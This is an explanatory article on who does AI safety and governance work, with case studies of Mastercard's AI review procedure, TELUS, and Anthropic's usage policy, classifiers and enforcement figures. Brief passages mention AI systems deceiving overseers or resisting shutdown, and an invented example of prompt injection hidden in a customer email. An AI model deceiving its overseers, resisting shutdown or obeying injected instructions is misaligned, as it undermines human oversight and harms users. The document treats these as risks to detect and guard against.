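# Who does AI safety and governance work day to day: policy specialists, evaluators and the people who translate between legal, engineering and leadership teams

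## The jobs, and how we know what they involve

AI safety is the work of finding out how AI systems can cause harm and making that harm less likely. The harm may come from people misusing a system, from a system making mistakes, or from a system pursuing goals its makers never intended. AI governance is the set of rules, roles and procedures that an organisation or state uses to decide how to build and use AI. For example, someone in safety might spend a week trying to get a model to explain how to make a poison, while someone in governance decides who has to see the result and what score would keep the model off the market. The governance rule determines what happens after the test, and it would be hard to enforce without one.

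Careers advisers tend to distinguish AI safety from governance. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* has separate entries for governance and policy, technical safety research and AI security. Many companies instead group their work on fairness, safety, transparency and privacy in AI products as "responsible AI". People also disagree about what "safety" covers. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes the field as a coalition of camps. Some researchers check whether models do their assigned task, and others worry about a system that deceives its overseers or resists a shutdown. Critics of that worry call it a distraction from bias, the exploitation of the workers who train models, and the concentration of power in a few corporations. People in one camp may not count another camp's jobs as safety work, which makes the field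 hard to measure.

### Eight jobs and the chain between them

Titles vary from employer to employer, and at a small firm one person may do several of these jobs.

| Job | What the person produces |
|---|---|
| Policy specialist | Rules for AI, or readings of what existing rules require, for a company or a government |
| Product policy manager | The rules for one product: what users may do with it, what it should refuse, how staff handle unclear cases |
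| Evaluator | Tests of what a model can do or tends to do, with an interpretation of the results |
| Governance lead | A working procedure for reviewing an organisation's own uses of AI, and a file on each use |
| Lawyer | Advice on which laws apply and how much legal risk a choice carries |
| Safety engineer | Safeguards that run inside the product, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access |
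| Regulator's officer | Requests for information, findings, and in some cases orders or fines |
| Auditor | An outsider's report on whether a system or company meets a stated standard |

Each of these people produces something the next one can use. One turns a concern into a rule, and another turns the rule into a test. The test result goes to whoever makes the decision, and someone records that decision.

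In an invented example, a pharmacy chain wants a chat assistant on its website. A pharmacist on the project worries that a parent will ask about a feverish child and get an adult dose. The lawyer checks what the law lets an automated service advise and finds that it allows less than the marketing team had hoped. The product policy manager then writes a rule that the assistant must not name a dose for anyone under twelve and must refer the parent to a pharmacist. The evaluator turns the rule into two hundred questions, most of them worded as a parent would write them, such as "he's four, about seventeen kilos, is it one tablet or half?" The assistant names a dose in nine of the two hundred, mostly in conversations where the child's age came up several messages earlier.

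Somebody with authority has to decide whether nine failures in two hundred is acceptable, and the product team wants to launch on Monday. The governance lead takes the result to the manager who owns the decision, and she holds the launch for two weeks. A safety engineer builds a filter that checks the whole conversation for signs of a child. The evaluator tests again with new questions, since the engineer has seen the old ones, and two failures remain. The manager accepts them on condition that a pharmacist reads a sample of conversations every week, and the governance lead files the rule, both scores, the condition and the manager's name.

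That file matters most to people who were not there. An auditor compares it with the standard the next spring. A regulator's officer handling a parent's complaint asks for it first, and the complaint may also lead the product policy manager to revisit the rule. Meanwhile, a policy specialist at the health ministry may be using a hundred such complaints to write a rule for every pharmacy in the country.

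At a large developer, writing the safety reports can be a senior job of its own, one that gives a close view of decisions but not necessarily a say in them. By his own account, which thezvi quotes at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. He was also the lead writer of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.) He then resigned, saying that the companies building the technology were not nearly careful enough.

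### From volunteers to job titles

Much of this work began before there were job titles for it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people in industry whose work included responsible AI projects. They most commonly described a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs against product performance, incentives that worked against responsible AI, and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. The paper borrows the term "tempered radicals" from research on organisations to describe employees who change a company through small, persistent steps while keeping their careers in it. When the researchers took early results to a workshop at a machine learning conference, one of the resulting recommendations was to give people at every level the power of veto, which suggests that the tempered radicals lacked it.

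*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of what happened next. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The reviewers noted each paper's methods and findings, then sorted the findings into themes.

In the studies from before 2023, responsible AI work was mostly improvised and usually started with an individual advocate. Fairness testing, which means checking whether a system treats some groups of people systematically worse than others, is the clearest example. Many participants had never done any. Some developers found a bias by accident or began a check after a water-cooler chat. Others were told to handle public scandals, and preferably avoid them, rather than look for harm. Records were often missing, so one team could not tell why another had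 chosen a particular measure.

From 2023, researchers start to meet people who hold posts as responsible AI engineers, data scientists, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Several companies have set up steering committees or oversight boards. Fairness specialists have built standing test procedures, and some teams now ask about bias while they are still defining the problem the model should solve. Staff log user-reported failures in internal databases, and at some firms good documentation counts towards a person's performance targets. Deng and colleagues link part of this change to regulation, which pushed companies towards internal audits and formal requirements.

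How far to trust this account depends on how the studies were done. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 papers, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 papers used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three used contextual inquiry, which means watching and questioning people while they work, and only two used controlled experiments. The participants were mostly Western. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the share of papers with American participants, about 80% in one passage and about 38% in another. Only nine papers had participants from Asia.

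The early studies are also hard to compare with the late ones because they mostly involved different people. By the review's yearly counts, 107 of the 161 papers date from 2023 or later. Once a company has a responsible AI team, researchers looking for interviewees will naturally contact that team, so some of the apparent change probably comes from who answered. Vaast avoided this problem in one of the reviewed studies by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, which supports the growth in concern but is weaker evidence for the growth in jobs.

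The shift is also incomplete, as Deng and colleagues stress. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development, and a similar number find that even people assigned to it often lack the training. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination law already applied, a small group of studies found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone qualified. Rakova and colleagues had anticipated this pattern. Legal compliance, corporate privacy and diversity work all went through the same stages, from published principles to dedicated staff to an argument over whether the staff had achieved anything beyond appearances. A new job title is evidence that a company spent money, but we need separate evidence of what that money achieved.

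The review excludes studies that looked only at public-sector developers or academics, so it has little on most people who work outside companies, such as government evaluators, regulators' officers and independent auditors. Information about their work has to come from other sources.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews are a good way to learn the order in which things happen, who has to persuade whom, and what people resent. But they are recollections, and the interviewer usually can't check them. A researcher would have to sit in on a review meeting to learn whether it changed a product, and give a checklist to some teams but not others to learn whether it makes products safer. The literature has very little of either kind of study.

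A survey can show how common an opinion is only if its sample resembles the profession, and this profession has no membership list to sample from. In their review, Deng and colleagues found four papers that compared how practitioners rank the aims of responsible AI. Privacy was at the top in all four. Fairness and transparency were fairly low in two and high in the other two, which the reviewers attributed to differences in who was sampled and in what setting.

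A job advertisement shows what an employer wants before anyone has done the job. Advertisements are useful for measuring demand because there are many of them, covering long periods. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ran a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) over American postings from January 2010 to February 2026 to estimate the demand for people who build AI systems. Safety staff are a different group, but the same method would work for them, and the skills listed in advertisements for governance jobs can be studied in a similar way.

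Single advertisements are useful for their wording. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes OpenAI listings from 2026 for people to explain the company's safety efforts to its own leaders and to the public. In one, OpenAI sought someone capable of "translating complexity without sacrificing precision". The listing is evidence that OpenAI wanted such a person, but not that it hired one or that its engineers cooperate with them. At least one of the listings has since disappeared, which is a practical problem with this kind of source.

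Official procedures include company policies, statutes and regulators' guidance. They are often the only place to find out who must sign and who makes the final decision, but they describe how their designers meant the work to run, and practice can be very different. Rakova and colleagues cite a count of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, and add that it remained very unclear how anyone put them into practice. Several early papers in the 2026 review found that a company's published principles had little connection with its technical teams' daily work.

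Former employees sometimes fill the gap, as Robinson did. They know which steps people skipped, but most who speak publicly left unhappy, so their accounts are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

### How many people do this work

The large developers do not publish how many people they employ in safety work. Olson's column of 18 March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, has the best recent estimate for the biggest of them. When the companies declined to give figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to work them out. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for staff doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It identified 373 people, a little over 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

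The estimate could be too high because Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward. It could also be too low because scraping public pages misses anyone who keeps no profile or describes the job in other words. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low, but none supplied better ones. Anthropic, where Glass.ai had found 119 people, objected that safety was part of all its key teams' work, not the job of one department.

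Anthropic's objection is partly fair, because it is hard to decide how to count an engineer who spends a third of her time on safeguards. But it is also convenient for a company, because outsiders can't check a claim that everyone works on safety. The 3% is best read as a rough figure for people whose public description of their job mentions safety. Many more people are concerned about the risks. According to NDTV Profit, more than 1,100 researchers at leading labs have signed a petition asking the American government to help slow AI development, about three times the number Glass.ai found. The estimate also covers only four developers, so it leaves out people like the governance lead at a bank or hospital who reviews AI that somebody else built.

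## Reviewing AI uses inside a company: Mastercard

Most organisations that need AI governance buy an AI system or build a small one on top of somebody else's model. A manager then has to decide whether it is fit to use. Mastercard has described in some detail how it makes that decision. The company passes payment messages between shops and shoppers' banks, and it uses AI to detect fraud and help decide which payments to approve. Many of its customers are large banks that expect to know how its models perform.

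The main account is in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* from the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. The report combines a survey with case studies that seven companies provided, so the Mastercard case is largely the company's description of itself. The IAPP published the report jointly with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and has Mastercard as a customer. The account may still be accurate, but nobody involved had much reason to dwell on reviews that went badly. The newer accounts come mostly from Mastercard's own managers and have the same weakness.

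### From privacy reviews to AI reviews

The programme grew out of Mastercard's work to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. While working on compliance together, the company's privacy and data strategy teams concluded that AI would need a framework too. In 2022, after almost five years of this cooperation, Mastercard combined the teams into a single AI governance programme. Derek Ho, Mastercard's deputy chief privacy, AI and data responsibility officer, instead dates the programme's start to 2019 in *Mastercard embeds AI governance to support production-grade financial systems*, a late 2025 interview with The Asian Banker. Both dates can be right if reviews began in 2019 and one team took charge of them in 2022.

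The privacy teams already used a process called Privacy by Design to check that each new product had suitable privacy safeguards before release. Işık (2023), in *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era*, explains that this process was the first model for the AI framework and then became part of it, running whenever an AI project raised a privacy issue. The IAPP found that other companies similarly add questions about AI to the privacy forms their staff already fill in. The result is an impact assessment, a review written before anyone uses a system that covers whom the system could harm and how to prevent that.

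### The procedure, step by step

A review starts with a scorecard. The product owner, the person responsible for the system on the business side, completes it before Mastercard builds the system or signs a contract for it, according to Dataversity's *Case Study*, a write-up of a conference talk by John Hearty, the company's head of AI governance. The scorecard covers, among other things, whether the team understands the data and techniques it plans to use and whether the system will be able to make decisions by itself. Mastercard also keeps an inventory of its AI systems, for the reason Ho gives: "If you don't know the AI system exists, you can't manage the risk."

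The core governance team then screens the project against company policy, focusing mainly on uses that involve personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. The company automates assessments of low-risk cases, according to The Road to Accountable AI's *Caroline Louveaux* (2025), a podcast interview with Mastercard's privacy chief. For other cases, the team identifies the risks and calls in relevant specialists, such as intellectual property lawyers or people from cybersecurity or antitrust.

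Hearty's rule is to assume a risk is present when in doubt. The product team will have to send evidence anyway, so it can show later that the risk wasn't there.

Any potentially high-risk use goes to the AI and Data Council, a group of senior leaders from several functions. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair it, so its leadership includes both the side of the company that protects data and the side that wants to use it. The core team and the council then tell the product team what it must do to reduce the risks. The earlier version of the council that Işık described in 2023 had four members (the heads of privacy, data, security and AI) and met only when a case needed it. It added other executives by subject, such as the head of human resources for a tool that assesses job applicants.

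Mastercard's job advertisements describe the reviewer's side of the work. The 2024 advertisement for a *Director, AI Governance* is for someone who reads product concepts and test results, recommends ways to reduce the risk, and, as the last check before launch, reviews proof that the team carried out those recommendations. In the 2026 advertisement for a *Manager, AI & Data Strategy*, the duties continue after launch and include reporting on each system's performance and on whether its controls still work.

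The IAPP and Hearty describe the core team differently. The IAPP lists lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. Hearty lists five specialists, none of them a lawyer: a systems architect, an expert in the rules that banks apply to their models, a builder of technical tools, a communications specialist, and Hearty himself, who comes from data science research. The IAPP was probably also counting the privacy side of the programme, while Hearty counted only the people who report to him.

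Either way, the team is small for its workload. Hearty said the number of systems it had to assess doubled every year until 2024, when it grew by 60%. He gave no totals, but at those rates the number more than tripled between 2022 and 2024.

### An invented example: an assistant for shopkeepers

Everything about the assistant below is made up, including the numbers and the arguments. Only the order of the steps comes from the accounts above.

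A product team wants to help small shopkeepers deal with disputed payments. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the shop has a limited time to send evidence that the sale was genuine, and shopkeepers keep calling the support line to ask what counts as evidence. The team plans to buy a language model from an outside supplier. A shopkeeper would upload receipts and emails, and the model would write and send the reply.

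The product owner fills in the scorecard before anyone signs with the supplier. She writes that the assistant will read customers' names, addresses and partial card numbers, work in six languages, and send replies without a person checking them. She also notes that she doesn't know whether the supplier keeps the documents.

The reviewer in the core team treats her uncertainty as a risk. He marks the project as potentially high-risk because it involves personal information and because a bad reply could cost a shopkeeper the money from the sale. Then he asks three colleagues for help. A privacy lawyer writes half a page requiring the team to remove names and card numbers before a document reaches the supplier. A contracts lawyer drafts a clause that forbids the supplier to keep the documents. The security specialist points out a risk the product owner had not thought of. A dishonest customer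 could hide instructions to the assistant in an email to the shop, and the shopkeeper would upload that email with the others.

The council gets a four-page summary and spends most of its time discussing the automatic sending of drafts. It wants shopkeepers to read each draft and press the send button themselves. The product owner objects that half of them will never press it. The council keeps the condition for six months and invites her to come back with figures.

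The product team receives a list of seven actions, each with the evidence needed to show it is done, along with a link to the company's bias-testing tool and a template for documenting the model. Ten weeks later it sends in the results. The reviewer accepts six but refuses to sign off on the seventh, a test of whether the assistant gives the right deadline equally often in all six languages. In Polish it gets 11 of 150 questions wrong, compared with two or three in each of the others. The team launches in five languages and goes back to work on Polish.

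The file stays open after that. If the supplier replaces its model or the product owner asks to restore automatic sending, the reviewer starts again from the scorecard.

### Who can say no

In the invented case, the reviewer and the council both refuse something, but it is less clear whether they can do so in the real procedure. The IAPP says that the core team and the council advise other departments on how to reduce risk, and it does not mention a power to forbid. Advice from a council of senior executives is hard to ignore, though, and its chairs could presumably stop most projects. The programme manager in a separate Mastercard job advertisement is responsible for taking escalations to the chief data officer and the chief privacy officer, which suggests that those two settle disputes.

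The refusals on record concern acquisitions. Işık describes a newly bought business that used AI to settle payment disputes faster. After the review, Mastercard decided not to merge that business's data with its own, because other systems might have used the combined data to identify individual consumers. Governance concerns also led the company to drop planned purchases of start-ups, two of them according to IMD's *Mastercard’s ethical approach to governing AI*. These expensive decisions are good evidence that the framework can change what the company does. They are weaker evidence of how reviewers treat an ordinary product team's proposal, since none of these accounts gives the number of proposals rejected, changed or approved unchanged.

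Delay can also act as a refusal. Işık wrote that the framework could take more than a year to apply to a new product. In *AI is easy to celebrate. It's much harder to run* (Ulrich, 2026), Mastercard's chief AI and data officer claims instead that established governance lets people concentrate on innovation and does not slow them down. He has an interest in saying so, but both statements may be true if simple cases now go through automatically and hard ones still take months. Published review times would show whether that is the case.

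Product teams can avoid review by not reporting their AI systems. In early 2022 Hearty found that colleagues were launching or buying AI systems without always informing his team, and that records for older systems were patchy or missing. He responded mainly by giving product teams reasons to cooperate. His team worked with developers on the bias-testing tool so that product owners who had to run a test could do so. It also wrote a template for documenting models with a data science team, and showed it to customers before they signed contracts to check that it answered their questions. Product teams can give the completed template to a bank that is about to buy.

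### Spreading the work: TELUS

TELUS, a Canadian communications technology company, is another of the IAPP's cases. Its Data & Trust Office sets policy, but much of the knowledge is elsewhere in the company. Executives in each part of the business appoint data stewards, who get special training and act as the local experts. Stewards help colleagues submit impact assessments and work out which datasets they can use responsibly. The office often asks stewards to pass on new rules.

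Any employee can join Mastercard's Purple Team, named for its mix of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and blue teaming (assessing and fixing those weaknesses). Members try to break AI tools before the company releases them to staff or customers. The company also has a Responsible AI Squad, which began as an informal gathering of engineers, policy staff and risk staff and now meets monthly to look at new uses of AI.

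TELUS also reduces the number of decisions anyone has to make. Employees use approved tools on a company platform, where TELUS hosts and controls models from outside suppliers. Once the office has approved a model and agreed terms with its maker, a team with a new idea can start from that model.

The two arrangements are likely to fail in different ways. At Mastercard, a few specialists see every serious case, so they can compare cases, but they depend on product owners to report honestly and can delay reviews. A TELUS steward hears about a project earlier but also works for the business unit that wants it approved. Volunteers will find odd failures that a specialist would not think to look for, but may miss legal ones. The IAPP's account of TELUS does not specify who decides when a steward and a project leader disagree, and gives no figures for what the Purple Team has caught.

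Other companies in the report fall somewhere in between. IBM adapted its system for tracking privacy assessments and placed compliance specialists in its business units to help assess new AI systems. At Boston Consulting Group, which builds AI for clients and for itself, consultants get an initial view of each project's risks before it starts. If the project goes ahead, a full impact assessment follows. Lawyers, engineers and security staff record their findings in a shared tool, where the project's sponsor can track how the risks change during development.

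### What the IAPP's survey found

The IAPP's survey covers a broader group than these companies, which had governance work to show, but its sample was not random. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered it in spring 2024, and the IAPP published the results in 2025, so the figures are more than two years old. About two-thirds of the respondents worked for organisations headquartered in North America. People who already did governance work were probably more likely to answer, which would raise the first two figures below.

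| Finding, spring 2024 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Organisation is working on AI governance | 77% |
| Organisation has a committee that deals with AI governance | 39% |
| AI governance budget is insufficient | 64% |
| Poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies is a challenge | 49% |

The 77% figure is easy to overrate because "working on AI governance" could mean anything from a full programme to one person drafting a policy. The 39% figure is more reliable because it is clearer whether a committee exists, although the IAPP's wording also counts committees that discuss AI among other topics. Only among organisations with AI governance budgets above $5 million did a majority, 62%, call the budget sufficient. Forty-nine per cent named poor understanding of the technology as a problem, the same share said their organisation did not understand its compliance obligations,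 and 31% reported a shortage of qualified professionals.

### Do committees reduce problems?

The IAPP says that organisations with an empowered and effective committee face fewer challenges. Its evidence is that respondents who complained of certain problems were less likely to have a committee. Of all respondents whose organisations were working on AI governance, 49% had one. The share was 39% among those who complained that AI governance had no voice at senior levels, 41% among those who lacked a clear mandate, and 37% among those whose boards did not understand AI governance.

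That doesn't show that the committees solved anything, because the IAPP asked each person only once and could not see whether complaints faded after a company set up a committee. The committee and the lack of complaints may both come from a chief executive who cares about AI risk, and who therefore sets up a committee and also gives the governance staff a mandate and a hearing at board level.

The pattern of complaints fits this explanation quite well. The clear differences all concern leadership: a voice at senior levels, defined expectations, a mandate and a board that understands. Complaints about money and staff hardly vary. Among those who named budget constraints, 46% had a committee, as did 49% of those who named a shortage of qualified people, the same as the group as a whole. But the numbers would look the same if a committee improved leadership's attention and nothing else, and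 the survey can't separate the two explanations.

The link may also be partly a matter of definition, since a committee of senior managers is itself a voice at senior levels, and respondents who have one are unlikely to say they lack such a voice. Size and investment also make the link harder to interpret. Committees were much more common in organisations that expected to need many more governance staff. Of those needing 21 to 30 people, 87% had a committee, compared with 36% of those needing one to ten.

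Better evidence would come from following the same companies for several years and measuring something other than opinions, such as how many systems reached customers without a review.

### Privacy teams are getting smaller

In many organisations, people who already have another job review AI uses. In the IAPP's survey, the privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, the same share as legal and compliance, compared with 17% for IT. Over half of the respondents expected privacy staff to take on more AI governance work.

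There now seem to be fewer of those staff. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in information security, audit and privacy, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people in 2025 to five. Of those surveyed, 47% said their technical privacy roles were understaffed, and 37% said their legal and compliance roles were. The technical shortage is a problem for AI reviews, where somebody has to read test results and judge whether they address the risk. In a team of five, the kind of work Mastercard divides between a core team, invited specialists and a council may fall to one person who also handles data breaches and customers' requests to see their records.

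ISACA's figures don't show how much of their time these teams spend on AI, and part of the fall could come from a change in who answered. The budget answers are consistent with the fall, though. In the 2026 survey, 43% of respondents said their privacy budget was underfunded, and half expected it to shrink within the next twelve months.

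## Writing and enforcing the rules for a chatbot: Anthropic's usage policy

Mastercard's reviewers can ask a product owner what she plans to do with a system, but the developer of a general chatbot has millions of users it will never meet, who can type anything. It therefore publishes rules, trains the model to follow them, and uses software to look for people who break them. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, has written about each part of this work. Most public information comes from the company's own pages and job advertisements, though outsiders have tested some of the results.

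Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts. The first lists prohibitions for every user, from designing weapons to writing fake reviews. The second covers uses that could damage a person's health, finances or legal position, such as ranking job applicants. For these uses, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation, and the person affected must know AI was involved. The third sets conditions for particular products, such as telling customers they are talking to a machine. Anthropic decides separately whether a model is too dangerous to release.

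### The people on the Safeguards team

Anthropic's Safeguards team both writes and enforces the usage policy. Its staff come from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

Policy design managers write the rules. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being*, a job advertisement from September 2025, lists developing usage policies, clarifying the enforcement guidelines and advising on safety measures among the duties. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager* (2025), a copy of the advertisement, also lists designing ways to test the model and gives the pay as $190,000 to $220,000. Anthropic preferred candidates with an advanced degree in a field such as clinical psychology, psychiatry or social work. Ryn Linthicum, who heads this policy area, has a master's in clinical psychology and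 previously led mental health policy at TikTok, according to ASU+GSV Summit's *Ryn Linthicum*.

Enforcement analysts read what the software has flagged and decide how to respond. In July 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* who can query data in SQL or Python, to document each decision and pass on unclear or severe cases. Machine learning engineers train the models that detect harmful behaviour, and software engineers build the monitoring systems around them. Anthropic has also advertised for someone to manage the outside firms that review content, including writing their procedures and checking their work. In July 2026 Axios counted 32 openings at the company for people to prevent misuse (*Help wanted*, 2026).

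### One rule, from sentence to appeal

The policy forbids using Claude to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm". Its examples are requests for methods or instructions, and for ways to hide self-harm from others. Anthropic has not published a chart of who turns this rule into a working safeguard. The table is reconstructed from its job advertisements and its own accounts, and the rows on labelling and the threshold involve the most guesswork.

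| Step | Job responsible | Question for the next person |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the policy | Policy design manager | Which conversations does this cover, and which only look similar? |
| Outside advice | Policy design manager, with clinicians and helpline specialists | What does a good reply look like? |
| Labelling instructions | Policy design manager, with enforcement analysts | Would two readers give this conversation the same label? |
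| Training data | Machine learning engineer | Which kinds of conversation are missing? |
| Classifier | Machine learning engineer | How many real cases does it miss, and how many harmless ones does it flag? |
| Threshold | Policy design manager and engineer together | What happens to a user we flag, and how many flags can we read? |
| Human review | Enforcement analyst | Did this person break the rule, or is the rule unclear? |
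| Appeal | Safeguards staff | Should the decision stand, and did the rule or the software cause the mistake? |

Telling Claude that you feel suicidal does not break the rule. The policy manager has to keep such disclosures separate from violations at every later step, because a person in crisis who gets a warning instead of help is worse off than before. The rule therefore creates two detection tasks, one to find people who break it and one to find people who may need support.

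The outside advice mostly concerns the second task. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis helplines in more than 170 countries, advised Anthropic on where and how a model should respond. Anthropic wanted Claude to handle these conversations with some nuance rather than refuse to talk. The International Association for Suicide Prevention is gathering further guidance from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. Anthropic also asks specialists to write difficult prompts and judge the answers, and uses the findings in its policy, training and detection systems.

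Engineers can use some advice almost directly. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year running test attacks on Claude in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. Advice on how to talk to a desperate person is harder to put into a list.

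Somebody still has to write instructions for the people who label example conversations. Anthropic's public accounts do not cover this step, so these four entries are invented:

- A nurse asks which warning signs to look for in a patient. Allowed, no banner.
- A man asks what to say to his brother, who keeps talking about death. Allowed, show the helpline banner.
- A student wants help with a story in which a character dies by suicide. Allowed, show the banner, and read the whole conversation for signs that the story is about the student.
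- A user wants help hiding injuries from her family. Breaks the rule. Show the banner and send the case to a reviewer with clinical training.

The third entry will cause most of the arguments. If labellers keep disagreeing about such stories, the policy manager has to rewrite the entry, because a model that engineers train on inconsistent labels will behave inconsistently.

Anthropic uses examples for both Claude and its classifiers. It trains Claude on people's feedback about how Claude should behave and on data the company generates from its own view of Claude's character. The classifiers are also Claude models, which engineers either train further for the task or simply give written instructions. When engineers only give instructions, the policy manager's definition more or less serves as the program, so a vague word in it leads directly to wrong flags.

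The self-harm classifier scans Claude.ai conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. It also picks up fiction centred on suicide and, according to Anthropic's published protocol, people who want to help somebody else. When it detects any of these, a banner offers helplines for the user's country. The banner does not reappear for about two hours.

A classifier of this kind typically gives each conversation a score, and the threshold is the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold finds more people in trouble but also interrupts more people who are fine. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* states the preference behind the banner: "We'd rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity". That preference is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and engineers can't derive it from the data. It suits a banner because a user can dismiss a mistaken one with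 a click, whereas a mistaken ban takes away the user's account.

Analysts handle cases that software can't settle. Anthropic has advertised for an analyst on user well-being to review flagged content and report gaps in the policy, using real cases, to the people who write it. The analyst also works with the product and legal teams on how to refer users to crisis services, and needs experience of measuring whether a safety measure worked. If Anthropic bans an account, the user can log in and fill in an appeal form, which the Safeguards team reviews.

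### Why most flags can be wrong

Policy staff and engineers need to understand the same calculation. In an illustrative case, 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
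| Does not break it | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags (about 8%) are right. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every bad one. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that break the rule, *c* the share of those the classifier catches, and *w* the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

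The policy manager should conclude that a flag can't justify a ban by itself, because automatic bans would hit eleven innocent users for every guilty one. She can still use a flag to trigger a milder response, such as a banner.

The engineer now knows to spend the next month reducing wrong flags. Catching all 1,000 bad conversations would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 9%, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. For the gravest harms, he might still work on catching the 100 that were missed, but the policy manager decides that.

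The head of enforcement has to assign enough analysts to review the flags. At two minutes each, 10,890 flags would take one analyst 363 hours, or about nine weeks full-time. A lawyer told that "the system flagged him" should ask what other evidence there is, and an executive told that the classifier catches 90% of violations should ask what share of its flags are correct.

One remedy is a second, slower classifier that checks only the flagged conversations. If it also catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, about 810 correct flags and 100 wrong ones remain, so 89% are right. That assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both could easily misclassify a short story about a suicide.

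The real figures for one detector are close to the invented ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates each conversation for possible misuse right after replying. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between two systems, which may both miss the same misuse. Each rating includes a priority score, so analysts can read the most urgent flags first. The system does not block anything by itself, which is sensible given the arithmetic.

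Some kinds of rule-breaking are much rarer than one in a thousand. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used a sample of 250,000 conversations and put requests that broke the election rules at about 0.002%. If that rate applies to the whole sample, it represents only about five conversations, so the estimate is very rough. At that rate, the illustrative classifier would catch 18 of the 20 bad conversations in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

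### How well the self-harm rule works

Anthropic tested its late-2025 models, which it has since replaced, on messages that clearly signalled risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. In longer test conversations it did so 86% of the time, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. In a third test, the models took over real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%. The drop from single messages to long conversations matters most for the policy team, because people in distress often reveal their situation gradually.

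Independent testers found a similar pattern across the industry. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models, and published the results in August 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with such writing even when the user's distress was apparent. The same case divides labellers in the invented instructions, and it seems to be hard for everyone.

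Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back. It still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because the model could not reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone to other help. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18. None of these tests measured how many people who saw the banner contacted a helpline, or whether it helped them.

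### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The latest count is in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in its January 2026 and August 2025 editions and in *Platform Security* (2025). The appeals figure for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign against account bans that cites Anthropic's page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
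|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest half-year, and Anthropic doesn't say why on its page. More users, wider detection or a wave of accounts created in bulk could explain the rise. The total includes bans for signing up from an unsupported country and for breaking the terms of service, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by rule, so it can't be used as a count of dangerous users.

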